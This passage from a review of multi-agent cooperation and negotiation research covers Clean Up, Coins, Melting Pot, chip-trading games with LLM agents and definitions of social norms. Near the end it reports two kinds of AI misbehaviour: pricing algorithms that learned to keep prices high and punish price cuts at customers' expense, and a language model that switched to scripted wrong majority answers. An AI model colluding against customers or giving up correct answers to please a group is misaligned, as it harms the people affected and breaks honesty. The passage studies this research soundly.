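| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Territoriality is 0 if players clean exactly the same parts of the river and 1 if their areas don't overlap. Turn-taking is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. All differences between conditions were significant for both people and agents.

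Identifiable agents cleaned more, which is unsurprising because the researchers had given them a reason to. The model's more interesting prediction was that groups would take turns cleaning rather than divide the river into territories. Human groups also took turns more when their members were identifiable, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The increase in turn-taking was small, though, and people already took turns a good deal when anonymous.

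It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from concern about reputation. People reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition (4.0 compared with 1.8 on a seven-point scale). But colours and contribution bars make it easier to work out whose turn it is, and people who did not care about their reputations might still have used that information to organise themselves better.

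### Coins

Coins is a smaller game for two players, who move around a room picking up coins. Each player has a colour, and each coin matches one of the two. Under the standard rules, any coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Players are tempted to do this whenever a coin of the other colour is nearby.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 20 coins appear, ten of each colour. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 10 points. If both take whatever they find and split each colour evenly, each earns 10 points but loses 10 because the other took five coins of its colour, and so ends with 0. If only one player is selective, that player collects five coins and loses 10 points, ending with −5, while the other ends with 15.

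In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used Coins to study which artificial partners people like. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge others on warmth (whether their intentions are good) and competence (how well they can carry them out). Researchers can vary the two separately in Coins, because a selfish or considerate player can be either skilful or clumsy.

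They trained agents to maximise

own reward × cos θ + partner's reward × sin θ.

At θ = 0° an agent's objective counts only its own reward, and at 45° it weights both players' rewards equally. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, while the considerate ones learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The researchers then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. They tested the resulting four agents with people in one-minute rounds, each with about 18 coins.

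In the first two studies, each participant played 12 rounds, three with each agent. After every round they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study added 2 points to every reward so that nobody could lose points, in case people were reacting mainly to losses. In the third study, participants played a round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. This is a better test of preference because their choice determined how they played the next round.

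| Study | People | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence | Fit using score | Fit using warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: standard rewards | 101 | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2: no negative rewards | 99 | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3: play again or alone | 301 | 2.10 | no significant effect | 0.10 | 0.24 |

An odds ratio of 2.23 means that each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. A ratio below 1 means the odds fall. Fit runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a statistical model accounts for people's preferences. In all three studies, people's impressions predicted their preferences better than the number of points they had earned with the agent, and warmth still predicted preferences when the researchers included those points in the same model.

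Unexpectedly, people in the first two studies liked an agent less if it seemed more competent. This may be partly because a skilful selfish partner is worse to play with than a clumsy one, and participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. But competence did not significantly affect whether people chose to play again, so the results don't show that people want incompetent partners.

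Warmth's advantage over score should also be interpreted with caution. The screen showed only the last three coins collected and no running total, so participants may not have known their score well during play. A warmth rating could have captured how often the agent took their coins better than the score did. Participants also rated the agents just before stating their preferences, and a general liking for an agent could have raised both. The written comments suggest that some participants felt strongly about the agents. One wanted to erase a selfish agent from the game, and another felt guilty about a considerate one: "I stole some of their coins because it was easy."

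### Melting Pot

In these experiments, researchers choose the partners. To find out whether an agent can handle social dilemmas in general, they need to test it with partners it has never met, as in zero-shot coordination. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard way to do this across many games.

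Melting Pot calls the physical part of a game, such as its map and rules, the *substrate*. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like. The agents being tested are the *focal population*, and some or all of the other players in the test come from a *background population* that the focal agents have never met. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population, and researchers may not train their agents in scenarios.

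Focal agents can be in the majority (*resident* mode) or in the minority (*visitor* mode), where they may have to fit in with the habits of the background players. In a third mode, *universalization*, every player is a copy of the same focal agent. This mode exposes agents that do well only because others do the work. For example, an agent that never cleans the river might do well in a mixed group but badly among its own copies, because none of them would clean it either.

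The main score is the average reward of the focal players, leaving out the background players. To compare games, researchers rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the scenario.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and allowed players in the same game to have different roles. Its version of Clean Up has seven players. In one scenario, three focal agents join four players who always clean, and the focal agents score highest by eating. In another, six focal agents join one player who cleans only while at least two others are cleaning, so at least two of them must clean to get its help. In Coins, an agent whose partner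 always cooperates scores highest by taking every coin. A high score therefore means that an agent responded to its partners in ways that increased its own reward, which sometimes requires cooperation and sometimes exploitation. Researchers also need the background players' rewards to see whether the agent's behavior left those players worse off.

Rescaling can also mislead. A random agent scores very poorly in Coins. If it scored −90 and the best agent scored 10, an agent that scored 0 would get 0.9 on the rescaled measure, even though two players who take every coin typically score 0. Agapiou and colleagues found a similar problem in their own results, where agents appeared to do well in Coins although none had learned to cooperate.

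Those early results are now mainly of historical interest. In both versions, the researchers used standard algorithms to train agents to maximise either their own reward or the group's. Only the group-reward agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up, but overall they did worse than the selfish agents. In 2021 Leibo and colleagues attributed some of the group-reward agents' failures to training only with cooperators, which left them open to exploitation.

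Some studies that use these games don't follow the protocol. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports scores in four Melting Pot games but leaves out the test scenarios and gives every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. This is reasonable for studying teamwork, but a shared reward removes any social dilemma, and the scores don't measure how the agents would do with strangers.

### What the contests rewarded

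In 2023, the *Melting Pot Contest* invited researchers to submit agents for games with mixed motives. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The winning team submitted a policy written by hand for the particular games, rather than an agent that had learned to cooperate in general.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined what the successful entries were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimated how likely each entry was to have each ability, and a base rate for how well it did in scenarios that didn't require these abilities. The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following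 conventions. The leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation hardly mattered.

The labels limit what this analysis can establish. For example, partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the model couldn't separate them. Some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted scores poorly for several entries. Still, the organisers reached a compatible conclusion about the score itself in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, which compares the rewards of focal and background players and supports using other measures alongside the focal average.

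A later contest, in 2024, tested LLM agents in Concordia, a simulation in which players describe their actions in ordinary language instead of moving around a grid. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

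### Can trained agents stand in for people?

Melting Pot's background players are mostly learning agents, some of them guided by short scripts. Doing well with these partners is arguably no evidence that an agent would do well with people. The kitchen experiments support this concern, since Carroll and colleagues' best agent had a smaller advantage when it played with people than when it played with simulated partners.

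The reputation study offers a more direct comparison, because people and agents played the same kind of game. Making players identifiable moved all four measures in the same direction for both, but the sizes of the effects were very different. Group earnings rose by 25% among people and 78% among agents, and turn-taking rose by 0.04 among people and 0.19 among agents. Some of this gap may come from differences in the game, as the agents' episodes had half as many steps and their apples grew back more slowly. On this evidence, researchers can use trained agents to decide which patterns to look for in human groups, but shouldn't use them to estimate how large an effect will be.

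Purely selfish agents are the least convincing substitutes for people. In Coins, they never discovered the benefits of leaving each other's coins alone, even after 50 million steps of training. One human participant understood this within a few one-minute rounds, complaining that "we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors." Hughes and colleagues found that standard selfish agents also failed to cooperate in Clean Up, whereas people kept cleaning even when they were anonymous.

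More than one social motive can make agents more cooperative. Hughes and colleagues got agents to cooperate in Clean Up by penalising them for *earning* more than others. In the reputation study, the main penalty was for *cleaning* less than others. An agent that behaves like a person in this game may therefore do so for a different reason, and could behave quite differently from a person once the game changes. Researchers could test which motive is closer to people's by showing players each other's earnings but not their cleaning, and then the reverse.

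## Negotiating who gets which resources

In the social dilemmas of the last section, each player decides alone how much to clean or which coins to leave. In a negotiation, players try to agree on an exchange or a division of resources before anything changes hands. (They can also negotiate over a general rule, as when people who fish the same lake vote on a harvest limit.)

A game can measure three things about a negotiation: how much the players gain in total, how they divide that gain, and whether they keep their promises. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others. Players may create a large gain and split it very unevenly, or agree on an even split and then break the agreement.

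### A trade in numbers

Suppose Ida has ten blue chips and Tom has ten green ones. Both value a green chip at $0.50, but a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ida and $0.80 to Tom. Every blue chip that moves from Ida to Tom creates $0.60 of value, however many green chips he gives her in return. Economists call a player's gain from trade *surplus*, which here is the final value of the player's chips minus their starting value.

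| Trade | Ida's surplus | Tom's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blue for 10 green | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 10 blue for 5 green | $0.50 | $5.50 | $6.00 |
| 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The first two trades are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other trade could make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the second, Tom gains eleven times as much as Ida, but she still does better than with no trade. The third trade is equal but wastes half the possible gain.

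Trading equal numbers of chips doesn't always produce equal gains. If Tom valued a blue chip at only $0.60, swapping ten for ten would earn Ida $3.00 and Tom $1.00. Players who can't see each other's valuations may still treat one-for-one as the fair rate, because equal numbers are the only kind of equality they can check.

Now suppose they agree to swap ten for ten, but nobody enforces the agreement and each must decide separately whether to send the chips. Ida's surplus comes first in each cell.

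| | Tom sends | Tom keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ida sends** | $3, $3 | −$2, $8 |
| **Ida keeps** | $5, −$5 | $0, $0 |

The negotiated agreement benefits both players, but carrying it out is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by keeping the chips, whatever the other does.

### Colored Trails

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced Colored Trails, a game for studying negotiation over resources among people, artificial agents or both. Each player has a piece on a board of coloured squares and a set of coloured chips, and tries to reach a goal square. To move onto a neighbouring square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. The colours stand for skills or resources, and a path across the board stands for a task that requires several of them.

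Experimenters can change the size of the board, who can see whose chips, whether agreements are binding, and how the game is scored. They can also make players depend on each other in two ways. A player has *task dependence* if it needs someone else's chips to reach the goal. *Reward dependence* means that a player's score includes part of what the others achieve:

score = own result + w × average result of the other players.

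With w = 0, only the player's own result counts. That result depends on whether the player reached the goal, how far away it stopped if it didn't, and how many chips it had left.

Grosz and colleagues had 208 computer science students play 143 games in groups of four, on a board of 6 by 6 squares with five colours. Agreements weren't binding. The game delivered all the chips together at the end of the negotiation, so players had to send theirs before they could see whether a partner had kept a promise.

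If w = 0 and players care only about their own scores, theory predicts that they will exchange nothing. The students exchanged chips anyway and benefited from it. The researchers also asked other students from the same population to program agents for the game, and wrote some agents themselves that varied in generosity. The table shows results for w = 0 on a board where everyone needed at least one chip from someone else and couldn't see the others' chips. Each group of agents was four copies of the same agent.

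| Group of four | Players who reached the goal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5 | 161 |
| Student-designed agents | 1.2 | 95 |
| Agents that never gave chips | 0 | 36 |
| Moderately cooperative agents | 2 | 137 |
| Highly cooperative agents | 4 | 237 |

The agents that students designed were less helpful than the students who played. On another board, one player could reach the goal without help, while the other three needed a chip that only this player had. In that role, 81% of the agents exchanged nothing, compared with 11% of people.

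A designer might worry that others will exploit a generous agent. When three highly cooperative agents played with one student-designed agent on the first board, their average score fell from 237 to 193, still well above the student-designed agent's 151. But on the second board, the student-designed agent averaged 198 and the cooperative agents 169. Generosity still raised everyone's score in these games.

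Reward dependence seemed to make people more helpful. On the first board, with everyone's chips visible, players' own results averaged 156 with w = 0 and 200 with w = 0.1. Even with w = 0.1, each player received only a thirtieth of what any one of the three others gained, so the scoring rule may have worked mainly by suggesting that the others' results mattered. On the second board with visible chips, a weight of 0.9 made almost no difference, which the researchers attribute to small numbers and players' mistakes.

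### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Understanding How People Design Trading Agents over Time*, Manisterski, Lin and Kraus (2008) studied broken promises in a simpler game without a board. Two players start with eight resources each, and each wants a particular set of three. A complete set is worth 200 points, and every resource a player holds at the end is worth 10. In each of ten rounds, one player proposes an exchange and the other accepts or rejects it. Then both send whatever they like at the same time, regardless of what they agreed.

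In one version, the first player starts with a complete set of resources and the second lacks two. Without trade, they score 280 and 80. If the second player trades three spare resources for the two it needs, they score 290 and 270. Both gain, but the second gains far more.

In equilibrium, the players nevertheless exchange nothing. In the last round, a player who sends a resource loses 10 points or more, and there is no later round in which the other player could return the favor, so neither sends anything. Backward induction then rules out exchange in every earlier round, as it rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

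To see whether agents would approach this equilibrium over time, Manisterski and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to program agents for the game. The students competed in four tournaments, split into two groups, each with its own version of the game. After each tournament, students received records of their agent's games and could revise the agent before the next one.

The agents' average score fell over the tournaments but stayed above the equilibrium score. In the version described above, the share of dependent agents that completed their set dropped from 55% in the first tournament to 30% in the second. The students had mostly not made their agents bargain harder, and some had made them more willing to compromise. But the agents broke more agreements, partly to get something for nothing and partly to protect themselves from others that did the same.

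Manisterski and colleagues report that most students improved on their own previous agents. But changes that helped one agent made the whole population worse off, so the designers were in a social dilemma themselves. The rules probably contributed to this. Agents were anonymous, so cheating in one game didn't affect an agent's reputation in the next.

Another way to deal with broken promises is to let players make binding ones. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adapts Colored Trails to study contracts that LLM agents negotiate for themselves. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, but one starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones, so they have to trade to reach the goal.

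### Similar totals, different bargaining styles

If the game carries out every agreed trade automatically, nobody can break a promise, so researchers can concentrate on what players offer and accept. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to compare people with two types of artificial agent.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, in games with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, the game assigns every player a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. Players take turns to propose a trade, such as four green chips for five blue ones, until each has made three proposals. The other two decide privately whether to accept, and if both do, the game picks one of them at random to trade with the proposer. Everyone can see how many chips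 the others hold, but not what those chips are worth to them.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games and made 1,296 proposals. Each person received the surplus from one of their two games as a bonus. LLM agents and Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. Each group contained only one type of player.

A Bayesian agent starts by treating every possible set of private values as equally likely. For each trade it could propose, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that someone will accept, then proposes the trade with the highest result. It uses the responses to narrow down the other players' values. Suppose it offers four green chips, worth $2.00, for five blue chips. A player who cares only about immediate gain will accept only if a blue chip is worth less than $0.40 to that player. If both players refuse, the agent rules out all blue chip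 values below $0.40 for both of them.

To compare games with different starting positions, the researchers calculated the largest total surplus that any reallocation of the chips could produce without leaving a player worse off than at the start. The table shows the average share of this maximum that each type of group achieved.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
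| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Bayesian agents gained the most, although their lead over people was not statistically significant in the two-colour game. They also had the advantage of playing only with copies of themselves, so their assumption that the others would accept any trade that brought an immediate gain was always correct. The self-play agents in the kitchen had the same advantage until they played with people.

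GPT-4o's totals did not differ significantly from people's, but it made different offers. In accepted trades in the three-colour game, people gave about one chip for each chip they received and gained $1.21 on average from their own proposals. GPT-4o gave about 1.8 chips for each chip it received and gained $0.44. The Bayesian agents gained $3.17. They usually asked for more chips than they gave, and other players often rejected their offers.

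Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one offers as a sign of fairness norms, and some participants said they had tried to be fair. But swapping equal numbers is also an easy rule to follow when a game gets complicated. People reported about the same mental effort with four colours as with two, which would make sense if many relied on a rule like this.

GPT-4o lost little by being generous in this study because its partners were just as generous. A group total can't show how GPT-4o would do against someone who made only selfish offers. Generous early trades could also use up chips that an agent needed later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, a trade worth $2.00 to the player, who had only one red chip left. The researchers found that GPT-4o agents often missed better trades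 in this way.

Both language models date from 2024 and are now outdated. The instructions also affect the results. Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer, smaller model, did worse than people at this game, even with refined instructions. But in a later experiment that used different instructions, groups of agents running the same model did better than groups of people.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

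That later experiment put the improved agent at people's disposal. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play three chip games in groups of three, with a different form of help in each game:

- The **adviser** recommended a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore.
- The **coach** commented on a move after the person had drafted it.
- The **delegate** made the move itself, and the person couldn't veto it.

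Everyone in a group had access to the same form of help, but each person decided on every turn whether to use it, and the others couldn't tell whether they had. Zhu and colleagues compared the groups' results with those of the people-only groups in the earlier study, which had achieved 53.7% of the maximum surplus by their measure.

| Form of help | People who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of the maximum |
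|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | |

People clearly preferred the adviser, often because it left them in control. Groups may have earned more with the delegate, but the evidence is weak. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10), and the comparison groups had played at a different time. The estimate also looks suspiciously large, given that groups made up entirely of the AI agent beat people by only 5.8 points and people in the delegate games used it for only about half of their proposals.

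Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's apparent advantage to what they call a human filter. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unaltered, whereas people who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, shrinking the trade more often than enlarging it. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their offer.

This can't be the whole explanation, because proposals made with the adviser's help worked nearly as well as the delegate's, with 158 accepted trades and an average joint surplus of $3.20, compared with 160 trades and $3.29 for the delegate. The difference was larger for proposals people made without help, which produced $3.11 per accepted trade in delegate games and $2.68 in adviser games. People may have learned to make bolder offers by watching the delegate, though nobody has tested this directly.

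The results give no sign that the delegate took advantage of the other players. People who never used the delegate for a proposal earned about 22% more than people in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who used it. However, the 22% gain wasn't statistically significant after correction either (p = 0.16), and these people had chosen to play without help, so they may have been better bargainers. The result might also change if people knew that an AI was making some of the offers. Future experiments could assign the delegate to one player at random and report how evenly the group divides its surplus, which the totals don't show.

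### Running group negotiations online

People in both chip experiments played on Deliberate Lab, a free platform for live group experiments. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers build an experiment from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a group chat, an election or a payout. Researchers can also program new stages, as they did for the chip game, and add LLM agents as participants or as mediators in a conversation.

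One person leaving a live experiment can spoil the game for the whole group. In the chip study, participants read the instructions and answered test questions on their own, then waited in a virtual lobby until the experimenter could form a group of three. The platform also lets experimenters see who has become inactive, send an attention check and remove anyone who doesn't respond. In its first year of public use, the platform had 9,195 participant entries. Participants passed 75% of the 527 attention checks, and experimenters removed people 393 times.

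LLM agents cause different problems in a live chat. They initially replied to almost every message, and faster models answered so quickly that they dominated the conversation. The developers therefore let agents decide not to reply and added a delay that imitates human typing speed. Some agents also made puns about animal pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear", so the standard instructions now include one to ignore the names. Experimenters comparing people with LLM agents need to look out for such quirks, since a label that is harmless with people may change how an agent behaves.

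Players in the chip game could make offers but couldn't chat. Adding the platform's chat stage would let researchers study persuasion and threats as well.

### Alliances without agreements

Negotiation doesn't always involve explicit offers. People also form alliances by doing favours and seeing who returns them. The Junior High Game tests this over many rounds. Each player starts with some popularity and tries to gain more, and in every round receives the same number of tokens to divide among three uses:

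- *Giving* a token to another player raises that player's popularity but does nothing directly for the giver.
- *Keeping* a token helps to maintain the player's own popularity and blocks attacks.
- *Taking*, or attacking, lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's, unless the victim has kept enough tokens to block it.

Tokens from popular players have a larger effect, so a popular friend helps more than an unpopular one. Two players who keep giving each other tokens both gain popularity. An attacker can gain it even faster if nobody defends or retaliates, and several players can attack together to break through a defence that would stop any one of them.

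*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026) compares two kinds of model to find out what strategies people use in this game. In models based on tit-for-tat, a player treats others as they treated that player in the previous round. In group-aware models, a player works out who belongs to which group, chooses a group to support, and then helps its members and defends it against outsiders.

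The researchers fitted each model to records of human play in two ways. In one, they searched for a single strategy that best described the average player, and in the other, for 100 strategies that together covered the variety among players. Groups of the resulting agents then played the game, and the researchers compared them with 15 human games on 11 measures, including average popularity, inequality, reciprocity and how far players split into camps. Lower numbers mean play closer to that of humans.

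| Model | One average strategy | A variety of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Group-aware | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The group-aware model came closer to human play in both cases, but varying the agents' strategies mattered at least as much. Tit-for-tat with varied strategies came closer than the group-aware model with a single strategy. Agents with one average strategy gave away most of their tokens and rarely attacked, which made their societies richer and more equal than human ones. Even in the best model, agents changed their allocations less from round to round than people did.

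Skaggs and Crandall then had eight experienced players play in games with four people and four of the best agents. In one game, two people attacked each other, and in the next round three of the agents and both remaining people sided with the better-connected of the two. Over all the games, though, people used 15% of their tokens to attack, and agents used 5%.

The players also had to guess who was human, knowing that four of the seven others were agents, and were right 56.7% of the time. Someone who labeled four of the seven as agents at random would be right 51% of the time, so the players may have done slightly better than guessing, but a study with eight people is too small to tell. Skaggs and Crandall conclude that the players did no better than chance, but they put chance at 57.1%, which is the score for labeling everyone an agent.

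## What makes a shared behaviour a norm

The one-for-one trades in the chip games may reflect a fairness norm or just a rule that is easy to follow. Both explanations predict the same trades, so a record of them can't show which is right. Deciding between the explanations depends on what makes a shared behaviour a norm, which researchers disagree about. Some count how many players share the behaviour, some ask what players expect of one another, and others look at how players treat anyone who deviates.

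### Norms and conventions

Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else is a convention, which the economist Peyton Young defines as "a pattern of behavior that is customary, expected, and self-enforcing." *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) contrasts conventions with *essential norms*, which deal with conflicts between individual and collective interests. A norm against littering is an essential norm because carrying rubbish home inconveniences the person who does it but benefits everyone else.

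The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that a norm can turn a social dilemma into a coordination game. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and suppose that anyone who defects on a cooperator suffers guilt or disapproval worth 3 points. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
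| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator (3 instead of 2), but defecting is still the best reply to a defector (1 instead of 0). So the game has two equilibria, and players will cooperate only if they expect others to.

Ye and Zino (2024) use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* because the value of both depends on how many people adopt them. They note, however, that groups often punish people who break norms, whereas the choice of hand for a wedding ring is an example of a convention.

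### Counting who does it

In simulations of artificial agents, researchers usually say that a norm has emerged once a set share of the population has adopted a behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports thresholds ranging from 35% to 100%. This definition is easy to apply and assumes nothing about what agents think. Because the modeller also chooses the mechanism that spreads the behaviour, such as learning or punishment, they already know why agents conform and may need only to count how many do.

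Counting how many people share a behaviour often doesn't show why they share it. Nearly everyone on a wet street may carry an umbrella, but they would do so whatever the others did. A low threshold for calling a behaviour a norm can also let two conflicting behaviours qualify. If 60 of 100 drivers keep right and 40 keep left, both behaviours pass a 35% threshold, although the drivers have not settled on a rule.

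Counting also misses a norm when people avoid situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so nobody could offer help and expect something back, and they hunted alone so they wouldn't have to share the catch. An observer would have seen little sharing, even though the norm explained much of what they did.

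### Expecting others to follow and approve

On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when enough people in a group meet four conditions:

1. They know of the rule and that it applies to this kind of situation (*contingency*).
2. They expect enough others to follow it (*empirical expectations*).
3. They believe enough others think people should follow it (*normative expectations*).
4. They prefer to follow the rule if they have these expectations (*conditional preferences*).

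The last condition separates norms from habits and moral convictions, which people follow regardless of what others do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever her colleagues do, but she wouldn't ask for a salary based on her education if she expected them to use seniority instead.

*Diagnosing Norms* (2017) uses child marriage to explain why the reasons for a behaviour matter. In two groups, families face intense social pressure to marry off their daughters at puberty, and they do so. The first group also believes its religion requires early marriage. Recording only the marriages would not reveal this difference. A campaign that changed what families expected of each other might end the practice in the second group, but would probably achieve much less in the first.

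The main objection is that these conditions demand too much thought. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that meeting them requires the ability to think about what others believe. Most developmental psychologists hold that children can't do this until about four and a half, yet younger children seem to learn norms. Bicchieri replies that people needn't consciously work through the conditions. Someone may tell the truth automatically, and discover only on meeting a group of liars that her honesty depended on others being honest. This is a good answer for adults acting out of habit, but it doesn't help with toddlers, or with artificial agents for which it is unclear what would count as an expectation of approval.

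### Maintaining one behaviour among several

Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, start from behaviour, defining a *normative regularity* as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community." Members maintain a pattern if their reactions to those who follow or break it give others an incentive to conform. These reactions can include violence, gossip and refusing to cooperate, as well as praise and granting higher status.

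A shared behaviour can be a norm even if nobody has a rule in mind. If everyone else on an escalator is walking, a person who stands still gets jostled and may learn to walk because it is more pleasant. A learning agent could pick up a norm in the same way. But copying alone does not make a behaviour a norm. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, exclude patterns that arise merely because individuals imitate those around them, without social pressure to conform.

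Anagnou and Salge adapt this definition so that researchers can apply it to any group, including one made up of people and machines. Their definition has three parts:

1. There is a regularity in the behaviour of a community.
2. Members maintain it. For this, they must be able to influence one another, they must each have a *stake* (something they act as if they care about), and they must be able to help or harm one another's stakes through reward or punishment.
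3. It is one of several regularities on which communities in similar conditions could have settled.

They also define a stake by behaviour. An agent has a stake in its points, for example, if it acts differently when it might lose them. This leaves open whether the agent has feelings or wants.

The definition leads to three tests, which researchers run in order:

1. **Does variation fall?** If members' choices remain as varied as they were at the start, there is no regularity to explain.
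2. **Does the pattern vanish when members can no longer affect one another's stakes?** In a game, this might mean switching off fines and anything else that players can do to reward or harm each other. If the pattern vanishes, members were maintaining it. If it survives, researchers ask whether members of the same community maintained it in the past. People who wait for the walk signal on an empty street, for example, may have internalised a norm that others once enforced. Such a pattern still goes on to the third test.
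3. **Do repeated runs end in different places?** Researchers start the game many times from similar conditions. If every run ends with the same behaviour, the structure of the interaction has forced the result. If the runs end differently, the behaviour is a norm. An alternative doesn't count if it would be stable once established but no run ever reaches it.

The third test is much easier to run with artificial agents than with people. The reputation experiment in Clean Up, for example, had only 24 groups, and so only 24 independent runs.

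The definition also counts many conventions as norms. In a naming game, for example, two players earn points for choosing the same name and lose points for choosing different ones, and that loss counts as a punishment.

### Five hard cases

Anagnou and Salge discuss all five cases in the table below. The verdicts under the other two definitions are inferred from the conditions those definitions set.

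| Case | Adopted by enough members | Bicchieri's expectations | Anagnou and Salge's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals drink at the only water source | Norm | Not a norm | Fails the second test |
| Trading firms race for speed | Norm | Not a norm | Fails the third test |
| Sharecropping terms differ between similar villages | Norm within each village | Depends on what villagers think is right | Probably a norm |
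| Pricing algorithms punish price cuts | Norm | Not a norm, unless algorithms can expect approval | Norm |
| A language model agrees with scripted wrong answers | Norm, if it agrees often enough | Unclear | Fails the second test |

The water source is the easiest case. A thirsty animal would drink there even if it were alone, so the pattern is due to the landscape rather than to other animals' reactions.

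The **speed race** among high-frequency trading firms is a harder case because the pressure is social. These firms profit by reacting to price changes before their rivals. A new fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed reduces the others' profits, and no firm would invest in speed without competitors. But every such market moves towards the fastest speed that technology allows. Firms could not settle on a slower speed because they have no way to punish the first one to exceed it. On Bicchieri's account, the race isn't a norm either, because firms invest to keep up with rivals and not because they believe that others think they should.

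In **sharecropping**, a labourer farms someone else's land in return for part of the harvest. Both sides share the risk of a bad year, which helps to explain why such contracts are common but not how large each share is. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. This is close to a natural version of the third test. To apply the second test, researchers would also need to know how villagers treat a landowner who demands more than the usual share.

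The **pricing algorithms** come from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which learning agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any price cut with a temporary price war. An example with invented numbers shows why the punishment works. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at the high price and 5 during a price war, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 15 for one round. If the price war then lasts two rounds, the seller who cut its price earns 15 + 5 + 5 = 25 over three rounds, compared with 30 for keeping the price high. Without the threat of a price war, cutting the price would be more profitable.

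Calvano and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with identical settings, and the agents settled on different prices in different runs. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with the speed race, where firms can't punish one another and the market has only one possible outcome. If the high price is a norm, it benefits the sellers at their customers' expense. None of the three definitions requires a norm to benefit anyone outside the group, or even its members.

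The fifth case is the **agreeable language model**. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again after a transcript in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, and did so more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain. By Anagnou and Salge's definition this is not a norm, because the other participants existed only in the transcript and couldn't react to what the model did.

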